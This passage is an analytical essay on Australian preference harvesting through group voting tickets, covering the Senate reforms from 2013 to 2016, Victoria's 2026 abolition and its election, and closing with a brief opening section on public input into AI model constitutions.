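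| First count | Australian Christians | 14 votes | Louise Pratt (Labor), Zhenya Wang (Palmer United) |
| Recount | Shooters and Fishers | 12 votes | Scott Ludlam (Greens), Wayne Dropulich (Sports) |

Neither the Shooters nor the Christians won a seat in either count. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Result of the Transfer and Distribution of Preferences* for Western Australia lists 21,310 first preferences for the leading Christian candidate and 13,543 for the leading Shooters candidate. By the fiftieth exclusion, votes from other parties had brought them almost exactly level, at about 1¾ per cent of the vote each. Whichever was excluded first had its votes transferred to other candidates, and this changed who survived the following rounds. Something similar happens in the invented election when six of b's voters choose e, which changes who wins the last seat.

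Green argues that a contest between two candidates with so few votes could never have mattered so much if voters had written their own preferences. That is a little too strong, because a close exclusion can decide any STV count, but tickets do make such exclusions matter more. When people rank candidates themselves, an excluded candidate's votes usually spread across several others, but in Victoria 97 per cent of the votes held by Fishing and Lifestyle went to Muir.

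The Greens and Dropulich asked for a recount, and the Electoral Commissioner ordered one covering about 96 per cent of the ballots. During the recount, officials discovered that 1,375 ballots had disappeared. They finished without them, and this time the Christians were 12 votes ahead, so the commission declared Ludlam and Dropulich elected. The number of missing ballots was more than a hundred times the margin, and those involved knew the result could not stand.

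The commission itself asked the High Court to declare the result void. Some of the parties wanted the court to settle the result instead, for example by using the first count's records for the missing ballots. The court held that the law did not allow this. The Electoral Commissioner, Ed Killesteyn, and the commission's state manager, Peter Kramer, resigned.

Western Australians voted again on 5 April 2014. Ludlam and Wang, one from each of the earlier pairs, won seats, while Pratt and Dropulich did not.

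The network was weaker by then, partly because some parties had embarrassed their own supporters. In 2013 the WikiLeaks Party had ranked Ludlam behind the Sports Party and the Nationals, although he was one of the most prominent parliamentary defenders of its founder, Julian Assange. Assange's mother was among those who objected. In 2014 the party put the Greens first. According to The Poll Bludger, the Sex Party and Animal Justice also seemed to be responding to complaints that they had favoured right-wing parties over the Greens. Supporters could punish a party for a deal, but it took a scandal to draw their attention to it, and they could vote again so soon only because ballots had been lost.

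### Were small-party voters over-represented?

In Victoria, groups and candidates outside the Coalition, Labor and the Greens won 16.6 per cent of first preferences, or 1.16 quotas. They got one of the six seats, or 16.7 per cent, which almost exactly matched their combined vote. Without Palmer United, which ran a much larger campaign than the rest, they had 12.9 per cent, a little less than a quota.

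Even without Palmer United, small parties in Western Australia together had more than a quota. Either result of the first election there would have given small parties one seat. Nationally, Green puts support for parties other than the major parties and the Greens at 23.5 per cent. Counting the repeat election in Western Australia, small parties and independents won seven of the 40 seats, or 17.5 per cent.

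These figures are the best defence of the outcome, and they answer the complaint that a tiny minority had stolen a seat from everyone else. But they don't explain why the seat should go to Muir, since Palmer United had seven times as many first preferences as his party. It is also doubtful that these voters were a group in any useful sense, since Family First and the Sex Party each ranked the other last among the contenders on the Poll Bludger's list.

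Green also disputes the total. He says organisers fill the ballot paper with extra parties so that people who can't find the party they want will settle for another, whose ticket then determines where their preferences go. He notes that when New South Wales cut the number of groups after the 1999 election, most of the small-party vote went back to the established parties. Some of the 16.6 per cent in Victoria may therefore have come from the crowded ballot paper, but there is no way to tell from the count how much.

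Pooling made it very likely that a small party would win a seat. In Western Australia, either Palmer United or the Sports Party would win one, depending on the fiftieth exclusion. In Victoria, a small-party win was less certain than Druery's promise at the first meeting suggested. On the Poll Bludger's reduced list, Palmer United, Family First and the Democratic Labour Party all preferred the Coalition to the Sex Party. If Muir had already been excluded when the Palmer candidate was, leaving Patten as the only small-party candidate, most of the Palmer candidate's 165,092 votes would probably have gone to Kroger, who needed only 69,408 more. The network needed its last remaining candidate to be someone whom almost nobody had ranked below the Coalition, and Muir, from an obscure party for motorists, was ideal.

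It was nearly a matter of chance which small party won. Druery told the committee, "I have a very good idea of who will be elected." He may have been able to narrow the field, but he could hardly have predicted the 14-vote margin between the Shooters and the Christians. Kevin Bonham, an election analyst, complained in his submission that results depended on "irrelevant events involving uncompetitive parties early in preference distributions". He added that a party could often have done better with fewer votes at some stage, because that would have changed who was eliminated next. This makes it hard to see the winner as the small parties' collective choice.

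### What voters could know

The Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters reported in May 2014. Its chair, Tony Smith, wrote in the foreword that voters had "no practical way of knowing" where their votes would end up. The system rested on the assumption that people who marked a party's box had studied its ticket and understood where their vote might go. But David Phillips of FamilyVoice Australia, a Christian lobby group, told the committee that reading the booklet of tickets at a polling booth would take three hours. Parliamentary Library researchers Lundie and McKeown wrote that most voters either did not know about the deals or did not understand them.

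Druery disagreed, and said voters should be able to understand the tickets. But even careful reading would not have shown them who could win. The Poll Bludger went through the tickets on the day they came out and excluded the parties it thought had "effectively no chance" of a seat, including Muir's, though it warned that with preference harvesting one could never entirely know.

The committee was hardly neutral, since its members included Kroger and Tillem, two of the candidates who lost in Muir's count. Fewer than 15 of the 77 parties registered for the election had made submissions, and only one micro-party, HEMP, had defended the existing system. Still, the finding about voters rests on the length and number of the tickets and on how the count works, which anyone can check.

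All the members wanted to abolish the tickets, let voters number as many party boxes as they liked, and allow people who ranked individual candidates to stop after six at an ordinary election. They also wanted to require each party to have at least 1,500 members who did not count towards any other party. Parliament abolished the tickets in 2016.

The committee rejected the idea of requiring a minimum share of first preferences to win a seat. George Williams, a law professor, had proposed four per cent, which no small party in Victoria reached, though Palmer United came closest with 3.7 per cent. The committee called any such figure arbitrary and preferred to change who controlled the preferences. Maley had warned that a threshold alone would probably pass the benefits of harvesting to parties large enough to clear it.

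## The 2016 Senate reform and the case for and against preference deals

The Coalition government did not act on the committee's proposals for almost two years. On 22 February 2016, it introduced a bill with hardly any notice, which the Greens supported. The Senate passed the bill on 18 March after sitting continuously for more than 28 hours, as Muller records, and Australians voted under the new rules in July.

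The law abolished the tickets. Voters are now told to number at least six party boxes above the line, or at least twelve candidates below it. Numbering a party's box ranks that party's candidates from top to bottom, and the ranking then continues with the party the voter numbered next. A ballot with fewer numbers still counts if the voter marked at least one box above the line or numbered at least six candidates below it.

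The rest of the system stayed the same. The High Court of Australia noted in *Day v Australian Electoral Officer for the State of South Australia* (2016) that officials still calculate the quota, transfer surpluses and exclude the lowest candidate as they did in 2013. A party still needed only 500 members to register. The Greens had opposed the committee's proposed minimum of 1,500, arguing that most parties start small.

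Parliament had therefore changed who wrote the rankings and how long they had to be, but not how officials counted them. This makes the 2013 and 2016 elections a fairly good before-and-after comparison. The main complication is that 2016 was a double dissolution, an election for the whole Senate at once. Each state filled twelve seats instead of six, and the quota fell from 14.3 to 7.7 per cent of the vote.

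### The measured effects

Most of the 2016 figures below come from Muller and from Bonham, who analysed the count soon after the election.

| Measure | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid ballots | 2.96% | 3.94% |
| Exhausted votes | almost none | 5.1% to 7.5%, depending on the method |
| Voters using their party's recommended order | 96.5%, through tickets | about 30% for the Coalition, 14% for Labor, perhaps 10% for the Greens |
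| Groups on the New South Wales ballot paper | 44 | 41 |
| Smallest first-preference share of a party that won a seat | 0.23%, or 0.51% without the void Western Australian result | 2.9% |

Invalid ballots rose by about one percentage point. Labor's internal analysis had reportedly predicted that ten per cent of ballots would be invalid, and the rule that allowed incomplete ballots to be counted probably prevented this. About 900,000 people, or 7.1 per cent of those who voted above the line, numbered fewer than six boxes. If officials had rejected all of their ballots, the invalid share would have been about ten per cent. Nearly two thirds of the ballots that officials did reject had no preferences marked, so they would have been invalid under the old rules too.

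Exhausted votes are harder to compare, because analysts stop the count at different points. Bonham gets 5.1 per cent by stopping once the winners are certain. Continuing the count gives a higher figure, because in some states officials excluded the last losing candidate just to settle the order of the winners. The electoral commission's figure is 7.5 per cent, but it found that 86.5 per cent of the exhausted ballots had already helped elect somebody.

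Opponents of the bill had expected a far worse result. Senator Bob Day of Family First spoke of "disenfranchising" three million votes, about a quarter of the total. The Labor senator Stephen Conroy said he had read that 80 to 90 per cent of people would number only one box. Something like this had happened in New South Wales in 2003, where a vote with one numbered box was also valid. But the instructions on the Senate ballot paper were to number six boxes, and 86.9 per cent of above-the-line voters numbered exactly six, while only 3.2 per cent numbered just one.

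Exhausted votes do cause one problem that parliament could have avoided. Officials fix the quota at the start, so as ballots exhaust, winners keep more votes than they need. In Tasmania the quota was 26,090, and late in the count Labor's Lisa Singh had 26,094 votes, so only four could pass to other candidates, although by then 24,790 would have guaranteed her a seat. Bonham thinks this came very close to giving One Nation a seat unfairly, and recommends lowering the quota as votes exhaust.

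The number of groups hardly changed. Organisers had less than four months to react to the law, and the halved quota made standing more attractive. Muller expected the number of parties to fall over several elections, as people learned that registering a party with a catchy name no longer helped them win seats.

The smallest winning share rose in 2016, even though the halved quota should have made it easier to win with a tiny vote. Day won with the smallest share, about 0.37 of a quota in South Australia, more than ten times Muir's fraction of a quota in 2013. Day still needed the lower quota to win. After a double dissolution, officials recount the votes for the elected senators using the ordinary quota, and in that recount Day's party, Family First, failed to win a seat, as did the Liberal Democrats and Derryn Hinch's Justice Party.

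Malcolm Roberts of One Nation won a Senate seat in Queensland in 2016 with 77 first preferences of his own, which looked like a return to 2013. His count was low because a vote above the line counts as a first preference for the candidate at the top of the party's list, who was Pauline Hanson. One Nation had more than a full quota, and Roberts started with the small surplus. He then overtook candidates from five other parties because voters for a wide range of small parties had ranked One Nation above the alternatives.

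### Elections from 2019 to 2025

The 2019 election is a cleaner comparison with 2013, because the quota was back at 14.3 per cent and a party still needed only 500 members. The Tally Room's *Senate preferences playing a bigger role* (2025) looks at the seats that no party filled with a full quota of first preferences. In 2013, parties that had trailed on first preferences won most of these seats. They won none in 2019 and only one in 2022. Parliament raised the minimum membership to 1,500 in 2021, so later results reflect both that change and the 2016 reform.

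In 2025 One Nation overtook Labor on preferences to win a Senate seat in New South Wales by 17,326 votes. It started with 0.42 of a quota, according to The Australia Today's *Shock NSW Senate result as One Nation beats Labor*, while Labor had 0.63 left over after its first two seats. The Greens' small surplus was distributed last. The Tally Room reports that 63.9 per cent of it went to Labor, 8.4 per cent went to One Nation, and the rest exhausted. Labor would still have lost if it had also received the exhausted part of that surplus. So preferences can still overturn a lead, but One Nation started with twelve times Muir's share of a quota and needed voters to number it on their ballots.

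Exhausted votes fell from 5.7 per cent in 2022 to 4.0 per cent in 2025, the lowest since the reform. Bonham (2025) attributes the fall to more people numbering beyond six boxes, ballot papers having fewer columns, and the Coalition putting One Nation on its how-to-vote cards. Parties still make preference deals, and some still have an effect. Bonham thinks Day would probably have lost in 2016 if the Liberals in South Australia had left him off their card.

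### Which part of the system the parties exploited

Officials counted votes the same way in 2013 and 2019, yet candidates who started far behind stopped winning. This suggests that the weak point was the delegated ranking rather than STV itself. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) offers some support. In simulated elections under eight single-winner rules, one-seat STV was the least vulnerable to strategic voting.

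Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 proof that one-seat STV is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate helps explain why. A ballot changes the result only by changing who is excluded. In some rounds the voter might be able to save the lowest candidate, but this changes whose votes transfer next and therefore who is at risk in the next round, so the possibilities can branch at every exclusion.

In practice, the calculation is manageable. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) wrote a program that follows these branches and ran it on millions of simulated one-seat elections, some based on real votes. In theory, the work could have grown by up to 62 per cent with each extra candidate, but with random ballots it grew by about 0.8 per cent. Even with 128 candidates, the program could almost always find a successful manipulation or prove there was none.

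A lone voter can rarely change the result, mostly because they have only one vote. In Walsh's simulations with random ballots, a single voter had a significant chance of doing so only when there were few voters and few candidates. Groups of people who all cast the same ballot did much better. With 100 other voters and 100 candidates, a bloc of about ten could make a randomly chosen candidate win roughly half the time. Random ballots spread support evenly, so this figure does not apply to a country with large parties. But every ticket created such a bloc, and its members did not have to meet or even know about one another.

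Tickets also made the other ballots predictable. In Victoria in 2013, about 97 per cent of the 3.4 million valid ballots followed one of the lodged tickets. Someone who knew the tickets only had to estimate how many votes each of the 39 groups would get, rather than guess millions of rankings. The public could read the tickets only after the deadline for lodging them, but an organiser who had negotiated many of them knew those rankings beforehand.

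Since 2016, party officials have had no such blocs of votes to offer. In that year's election, supporters of the Sex Party and HEMP, which ran together, ranked One Nation above the other small parties still competing for Queensland's last seat. Both parties would probably have refused a preference deal that did the same.

Compulsory full ranking may also have mattered. It ended at the same time as the group voting tickets, so we cannot separate their effects using the Senate results alone. But parties in New South Wales won seats by harvesting preferences in 1999 without compulsory full ranking, so in the Senate it probably just made harvesting easier.

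The other condition is easy party registration, which gave organisers more parties to collect votes with but was not enough on its own. In 2016, 66 parties stood under the 500-member rule, up from 35 in 2004, but nobody repeated Muir's win. The deals of 1984 and 2004 did not depend on easy registration.

STV is part of the problem. The lower places on a ticket had value only because STV uses them, and its exclusions let a gap of 14 votes between two losing candidates decide who went to the Senate. If only first preferences counted, parties would have had nothing to trade. But voters can fill in the lower places themselves, and then nobody can promise those preferences to another party in advance.

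### The defence of the deals

Muir was entitled to the seat because Parliament created the tickets, parties lodged them openly, and officials had to display them at polling places. But that doesn't settle whether the rule was a good one. Displaying the tickets did little to help voters, since reading the booklet would have taken three hours.

Defenders can also say that voters chose the party's ranking when they chose the party. The old ballot paper told them to mark "the voting ticket you wish to adopt as your vote". This seemed reasonable in 1983, because most people copied their party's how-to-vote card anyway. But in 2016, when people had to write the numbers themselves, only about 30 per cent of Coalition voters followed their party's card exactly, and far fewer Labor and Greens voters did. Most small parties' cards had almost no effect.

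One weakness of that evidence is that many micro-parties had nobody outside the polling places to hand out cards, so some supporters who didn't follow a recommendation may never have seen one. Bonham also suspects that the 2013 deals had made people distrust party recommendations. Still, if most voters had been happy with their party's order, more of those who were handed a card would probably have copied it.

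The best argument for the deals is that small groups need to pool their votes. Ten parties with two per cent each have more than a quota between them, but each will lose if their votes aren't combined. The 2016 results show this problem. Six smaller parties, not counting the Greens, won 13.6 per cent of first preferences and 11 of the 76 seats (14.5 per cent). The remaining groups and candidates won 12.8 per cent of first preferences and no seats.

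Small-party voters could still pool their votes without preference deals. Muller reports that 83.9 per cent of above-the-line votes for minor parties ended up with a party that won a seat or with the last one to miss out. Among the ten largest minor parties, up to 70 per cent of a party's voters ranked the Coalition, Labor or the Greens second or third. Evidently, many small-party voters didn't want just any small party to win. Parties with similar supporters can also merge or stand together in one column, where voters can see both names.

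Parliament of Australia's *Advisory report on the Commonwealth Electoral Amendment Bill 2016* (2016) includes a dissent by the committee's Labor members, who wrote that the bill was driven by "the political self-interest of the Liberal Party and the Greens". They argued that it would shut out new parties, and quoted evidence from Green that the Coalition could win 38 seats at a double dissolution, enough to block anything in the Senate. Muir wrote a separate dissent.

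Labor also objected to the haste. Albanese (2016), in *Commonwealth Electoral Amendment Bill 2016 Second Reading*, called the agreement a "dirty deal" that parliament had not properly scrutinised. The committee had only nine days to report, and SBS's *Labor's failed bid to delay Senate reforms* (2016) reports that the government and the Greens defeated an attempt to extend the deadline to May. The complaint about process seems fair, because parliament was rewriting the rules for an election a few months away and the parties in favour expected to benefit from them.

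Labor's objection to the substance is harder to accept. The government senator Linda Reynolds replied that Labor's national secretary had asked for much the same changes two years earlier (Reynolds 2016, in *Election of Senators*), and Labor's members had joined the unanimous 2014 report. In a February 2016 poll, 53 per cent of people approved of the changes and 16 per cent disapproved. Majorities of both Coalition and Labor voters approved.

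The reform has not produced the Coalition majority that was predicted. The Coalition won 30 seats in 2016 and held 27 after the 2025 election, its fewest since the Senate was enlarged in 1984, according to Green's *The Senate results*. The 2025 election also left a record 20 senators who belonged to neither Labor nor the Coalition. The parties that passed the reform may have been acting in their own interest, but the new rules did not prevent others from winning seats.

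### Day's case in the High Court

Bob Day, who had won his seat in 2013 with help from the Minor Party Alliance, asked the High Court to strike down the new law. All seven judges rejected the challenge on 13 May 2016, less than two months after the bill became law. They said none of his arguments had merit.

Day first argued that voting above the line and voting below it were two "methods" of choosing senators, but the constitution requires one uniform method for all the states. The judges answered that this requirement is meant to make the states use the same system, and that one system can give voters more than one way to mark a ballot.

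He then argued that the constitution requires the people to choose senators directly, and that a vote above the line goes through a party as an intermediary. The judges held that a voter who numbers a party's box is voting for the candidates printed underneath it, so the vote is as direct as one below the line. An electoral college would be different, because its members would choose the senators.

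Day complained that votes were wasted because the quota left up to a seventh of voters without a winning candidate, and because ballots with only six parties numbered could exhaust. The judges found no constitutional principle of "direct proportionality" that this could breach. Voters were free to number every box, so any harm to minor parties came from voters' own choices. The judges also rejected the claim that the ballot paper misled people by not mentioning that one box was enough. The ballot paper correctly stated the legal requirement, and the rule accepting a single numbered box existed to save ballots that fell short of it.

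Day's last argument, that the law damaged representative government, added nothing to the others. Several of his complaints would have applied at least as well to the group voting tickets that had helped him win. For example, a party is more of an intermediary when its official ranks dozens of rival candidates for the voter than when a box on the ballot stands for the party's own candidates.

The court did not condemn preference deals in this judgment, however. It had upheld the tickets in 1984, and single judges had rejected several later challenges. Goss (2016), in *Judgment, Day*, took the new decision as a reminder that the constitution gives parliament considerable flexibility over how elections work. Both the old and new systems were lawful, so the case against the deals has to rest on grounds other than legality.

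### Telling a fair compromise from an abuse

Politicians routinely make deals, and a small party that never compromised would achieve very little. Three tests for judging a deal that uses other people's votes seem to follow from the arguments about group voting tickets.

Voters should be able to find out, with ordinary effort, who might get their vote, and it isn't enough for the information to exist somewhere. A how-to-vote card listing six parties easily passes this test, as does a ballot column with two parties' names at the top. A network of tickets fails because its effect depends on dozens of other rankings and on the order in which candidates are excluded. Labor's 2004 deal is harder to judge. Supporters could have read that the party's ticket ranked Family First above the Greens, but Labor itself had misjudged what this would do.

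Before 2016, voters who liked a party but not its preference deals could refuse the deals only by numbering every candidate themselves. In New South Wales in 2013, 97.9 per cent of voters marked a party box instead. Refusing is much easier now. In 2016, Labor put Lisa Singh sixth on its Tasmanian list and did not expect her to win from there. Over 28 per cent of Tasmanians voted below the line that year, ranking individual candidates, and she won entirely on their votes. She was the first candidate since 1955 to win a Senate seat out of the party's order.

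Voters can hold a large party to account for an unpopular deal because it has votes to lose at the next election. The Three Day Weekend Party had much less to lose, and by 2013 Druery could negotiate for other parties without standing for election himself. The WikiLeaks Party did change course, but only after a public scandal. The 2016 agreement between the Coalition and the Greens was hurried and self-interested, but voters could more easily hold those parties to account, because senators voted on the bill in public and every Senate seat was up for election less than four months later.

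## Western Australia and Victoria: the last group voting tickets, 2021 to 2026

The 2016 reform applied only to the Senate, and Western Australia and Victoria kept using group voting tickets for their upper houses. Western Australia last used them in March 2021. In its Mining and Pastoral region, Wilson Tucker of the Daylight Saving Party won a seat with 98 first preferences, about 0.2 per cent of the vote. The region had six seats, so a quota was about a seventh of the vote, and Tucker had to get nearly all of his quota from other parties' tickets.

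It is usually hard to tell whether voters would have minded where a ticket sent their votes, but here a referendum gives some idea. In 2009 the region voted against daylight saving, the one well-known policy of the party that later won a seat through the tickets. The referendum doesn't prove that these voters would have ranked Tucker last, because he would vote on many other things in parliament.

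That November the state parliament passed a law that abolished the tickets and merged the six regions into a single electorate. Because the new electorate fills 37 seats at once, the quota fell to about 2.6 per cent. A small party can hope to reach that with its own supporters and a few preferences that voters write themselves. Victoria abolished its tickets five years later without lowering the quota, and its small parties objected strongly.

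### Victoria's small parties in 2018 and 2022

The Tally Room points out that Victoria began using the tickets in 2006, after New South Wales had given them up. Its eight regions elect five members each, so the quota is 16.7 per cent, higher than at an ordinary Senate election.

In 2018 seven small parties still won ten of the 40 seats, while the Greens lost four of their five, according to Fiona Patten's *Victorian election Upper House calculation results confirm Labor, crossbench domination*. Two of that year's winners had less than one per cent of first preferences, as the government later told parliament in debate (Parliament of Victoria, *Electoral Amendment (Miscellaneous Matters) Bill 2026*, 2026).

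The Conversation's *Final Victorian election results* gives the changes four years later. Leaving out Labor, the Coalition and the Greens, the seats were:

| Party | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Derryn Hinch's Justice Party | 3 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrats | 2 | 1 |
| Animal Justice | 1 | 1 |
| Shooters, Fishers and Farmers | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainable Australia | 1 | 0 |
| Transport Matters | 1 | 0 |
| Reason | 1 | 0 |
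| Legalise Cannabis | 0 | 2 |
| Democratic Labour Party | 0 | 1 |
| One Nation | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The seven parties that won seats in 2018 held only three seats between them after the 2022 election. Small parties rise and fall quickly under any system, but this much turnover fits Green's description of the tickets as a lottery. Together, small parties could expect to win several seats at each election, but a party that won one had little reason to expect to keep it.

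In a covert recording made before the 2022 election, Glenn Druery, who organised the 1999 and 2013 networks, boasted about his method and outlined a $55,000 fee, according to AAP's *Upper house shake-up looms as old voting system binned*. Two parties had paid him to negotiate for them at the 2013 federal election.

The Victorian government later argued that paid negotiators disadvantaged parties that couldn't afford them. That alone is a weak objection, since parties also pay for advertising. But advertising has to persuade voters, while a preference negotiator only has to persuade party officials.

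Victoria still used group voting tickets that year. Georgie Purcell of Animal Justice won a seat in the Northern Victoria region with 1.53 per cent of first preferences, less than a tenth of a quota.

### Two committee reports

The Victorian parliament's Electoral Matters Committee reviewed the 2022 election and recommended in July 2024 that the state abolish the tickets, but left the details to a second inquiry. The main concerns raised in its review were that voters did not understand where their votes would go and that the results did not reflect their preferences.

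Refusing a ticket was much easier in Victoria than in the old Senate system, because people who voted below the line had to number only five candidates rather than every candidate on the paper. Yet the Legalise Cannabis member Rachel Payne said in her speech *Electoral Amendment Bill* that about 95 per cent of voters still marked a single party box. This was close to the share in the Senate, where refusing could mean writing more than a hundred numbers. Making tickets easier to refuse evidently does little good if voters don't know about the preference deals behind them.

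In its second report, in December 2025, the committee recommended abolishing the tickets in time for the 2026 election (The Tally Room, *Victoria moves towards abolishing GVT*). It also wanted an independent body, such as an expert panel or a citizens' assembly, to consider whether the upper house should keep its eight regions.

David Ettershank of Legalise Cannabis, the committee's only small-party member, wanted the state to do both at once. The report lists how members voted on several key questions, and each time Ettershank voted the opposite way from all the Labor, Coalition and Greens members.

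### Decoy parties

The Tally Room's *Victorian upper house ballot papers shrink to 16-year low* (2026) reports that the right-wing campaigner Avi Yemini founded three parties to harvest upper-house preferences under the old rules: Free Palestine, Climate Action Now, and I'm Voting to Avoid the Fine. (Voting is compulsory in Australia.) The first two names would appeal mainly to people on the left, and a ticket would have let Yemini deceive them by sending their votes to the right.

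Organisers had registered parties with attractive names in 1999 too, but many parties in the later networks held the views their names suggested. The HEMP party, whose voters helped elect Muir in 2013, wanted to legalise cannabis. Its supporters were right about the party they had chosen, even if they didn't know where its ticket would direct their preferences. Someone who voted for Free Palestine expecting to support a pro-Palestinian party would have been wrong about their first preference as well.

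This removes the best argument for letting a party fill in its voters' rankings, that people who agree with a party on the issue they care about most have some reason to trust its opinion of the other parties. If the party only pretended to agree with them, its ranking may be close to the reverse of their own.

A decoy also does more damage per vote than a party that merely wastes votes. Suppose a left-wing candidate leads a right-wing one by 190 votes to 179 for the last seat. A decoy takes six votes from the left-wing candidate, and its ticket passes them to the right-wing one, who wins by 185 to 184. If those six people had stayed at home, the left-wing candidate would still have won by 184 to 179.

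A decoy party also has little to fear from its supporters, because it exists only to collect votes for its opponents and has no loyal following to lose. The WikiLeaks Party, by contrast, changed its ranking after 2013 because people who admired Assange were furious with it.

Decoys are in one respect easier to deal with than ordinary harvesting. Voters could hardly work out what a network of tickets would do, but knowing who founded Free Palestine would probably be enough for them to recognise it as a decoy.

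Premier of Victoria's *Making Victoria's Elections Fairer and More Transparent* (2026) announced that the electoral commission would have to publish information about new parties, because voters cannot always tell from a party's name who is behind it. But the minister's description of the register mentions only a party's name and the date and period of its registration as a new entrant. Those details would not show that Yemini had founded Free Palestine. Even a fuller register would help only the voters who looked at it, and few voters seem to have made much use of the posters showing the tickets in polling booths.

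Abolishing the tickets did more, because Yemini could no longer decide where the votes went next. His parties' names still appeared on ballot papers in November 2026, but only for the lower house, where voters rank every candidate themselves. The parties ran 13 candidates in five inner-city seats with many Greens voters: Footscray, Northcote, Pascoe Vale, Prahran and Preston.

Ben Raue of The Tally Room could not see what the strategy was. Someone who put Climate Action Now first would presumably rank the other parties as usual, and the vote would move to one of them once the decoy was eliminated. The decoys could have steered people with how-to-vote cards, but Raue doubted that they would try hard to hand any out. The Greens won at least four of the five seats, according to The Queenslander's *Greens prepare for Australian first as count drags on* (2026).

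### The 2026 law

The abolition bill reached Victoria's upper house on 30 July 2026 and passed in August, less than four months before the election. Only four members voted against it: Purcell, Payne, Jeff Bourman of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers, and David Limbrick of the Libertarians.

Under the law, voters are instructed to number at least five party boxes above the line, and the numbers work as they do in the Senate. An above-the-line ballot with fewer than five numbers or a gap in the numbering still counts. Voters who rank individual candidates instead still have to number at least five.

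Bonham (2026), in *How To Make The Best Use Of Your Vote*, told Victorians that they no longer had to worry about where a party might send their preferences, "because it can't". Parties can still recommend an order. A One Nation how-to-vote card published by the Victorian Electoral Commission asked supporters in Eastern Victoria to put the Shooters second, Sustainable Australia third, the Coalition fourth and the Democratic Labour Party fifth. In Northern Metropolitan, the card put Family First second and the Australian Democrats fifth. These recommendations may well come from deals, but they affect only the ballots of voters who copy the card.

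One public body in Victoria, the City of Melbourne, still used the tickets for its council elections, which the state bill did not cover. In September the upper house amended a separate bill to abolish them there too, before the next council election in late 2028. Raue believes this was the last use of the tickets for public office in Australia. Some student associations were using them around 2005 to simplify very large ballot papers, and he could not rule out that other bodies still use them.

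### The small parties' objection

By this stage, hardly anyone defended the tickets themselves. "Nobody wants group voting tickets," Purcell told AAP, but she did not want reform rushed through just before an election. The small parties' main complaint was that the state had kept the 16.7 per cent quota. Payne argued that abolition on its own would make it almost impossible for new parties and independents to win, because they would need large campaign budgets to get enough first preferences.

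They were probably right about the effect. Raue, who supported abolition, agreed that parties smaller than the Greens would rarely win a seat in five-member regions. If Victoria elected all 40 members statewide, the quota would be about 2.4 per cent, and a party with three per cent of the vote would be sure of a seat. But changing the regions requires a referendum, whereas parliament could abolish the tickets without one.

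As an example of what small-party members had achieved, Payne also credited Fiona Patten, who lost to Muir in 2013 and later won a seat in Victoria's upper house, with starting campaigns for voluntary assisted dying and medically supervised injecting rooms. The Labor government then took up both. This is a good reason to want small parties in parliament, but a weaker one for letting preference deals determine which ones get in, since Patten's party, Reason, lost its only seat in 2022 with the tickets still in place.

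Waiting for a referendum on the regions would also have kept the tickets for years, perhaps indefinitely. But the small parties worried that once the tickets were gone, the large parties would have little reason to hold a referendum. Raue thought the large parties might well decide they liked the existing regions. Western Australia avoided this problem by abolishing the tickets and the regions in the same law.

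Payne also objected to the timing. She asked how the commission could explain the change to everyone in three months, when nearly all voters were used to marking one box and over 45 per cent of people in her region were born overseas. A single number still makes a valid vote, so ballots from people who missed the message would be counted, but they would exhaust if the party marked dropped out of the count.

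### The 2026 election so far

The new rules reduced the number of upper house candidates from 454 in 2022 to 303. The number of groups in each region fell from at least 22 to between 11 and 15, making the ballot papers the smallest since 2010.

The tickets never applied to the lower house, and nominations there hardly changed, falling from 740 to 734. It is therefore unlikely that people had just lost interest in standing for parliament, and the end of the tickets is the obvious explanation for the drop in upper-house nominations.

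The Senate ballot papers barely shrank in 2016, but the quota was halved that year, whereas Victoria's quota did not change. In Victoria's 2022 election, the same 22 parties stood in every region, since each region gave them another chance to win a seat on a lucky flow of preferences. In 2026 only eight parties stood in every region, counting the Coalition as one. Animal Justice stood in two regions, and the Shooters and the Libertarians stood in three each.

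With fewer groups, five numbers also cover a larger share of the groups on a ballot paper, between 33 and 45 per cent compared with about 22 per cent on most of the 2022 papers, so fewer votes should exhaust.

Victorians voted on 28 November, and the upper-house count is unfinished. The Queenslander's *The real risk facing Victoria’s coalition government* (2026) reports that officials had counted about a third of the ballots by the evening of 2 December and that results should start arriving from 16 December. An early projection in the same article gave the Coalition 11 seats, One Nation as many as eight, and Labor and the Greens six each. MacroBusiness' *For some a One Nation triumph, for others a deep disappointment* (2026) reports that by 6 December the ABC, the national broadcaster, was projecting nine seats for One Nation, with five of the 40 seats still in doubt.

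Payne looks likely to lose. With ballots from roughly 26 per cent of enrolled voters counted, Sheldon (2026), in *Payne set to lose seat as Legalise Cannabis faces Victorian parliamentary wipeout*, put her party on 3.12 per cent in her region, twice the share that won Purcell her seat in 2022. According to The Queenslander's *Upper-house vote change could hand One Nation power* (2026), Purcell had predicted that the reform would make the crossbench (members outside the government and the main opposition) "extinct". With five seats undecided, it is too early to say whether any of the smallest parties will survive.

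In early lower-house figures, the Coalition, One Nation, Labor and the Greens together have about 88 per cent of first preferences, and small parties and independents have the other 12 per cent or so. If the upper-house vote is similar and spread fairly evenly across the regions, these smaller groups would together fall short of a quota in every region, even if all their voters ranked the other small groups next. Under the tickets, they could have made up the difference with larger parties' leftover votes.

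Payne had also warned that the reform would give One Nation "a huge leg-up" and the balance of power, with 12 or 13 seats. One Nation does seem to have the balance of power, but it won about 20 per cent of the lower-house vote. With that much support in each region, it would have had a full quota, and so a seat, in all eight regions under the old system too. The reform may have helped it win one or two more.

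Labor, which Payne had expected to keep its seats, dropped from 15 to a projected six after its vote collapsed to 18 per cent.

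## Public votes on principles for AI models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. Participants gave their own answers, so no party official could promise their votes to somebody else. But the companies and their partners chose the participants, wrote or screened the options, and decided what to do with the results.

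In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two answers to a prompt and chooses the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called a constitution. Anthropic uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Claude's constitution was a list of principles that Anthropic's employees had put together. Anthropic acknowledged in its blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* that this gave its developers an outsized role in choosing the model's values. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask members of the public to write an alternative.

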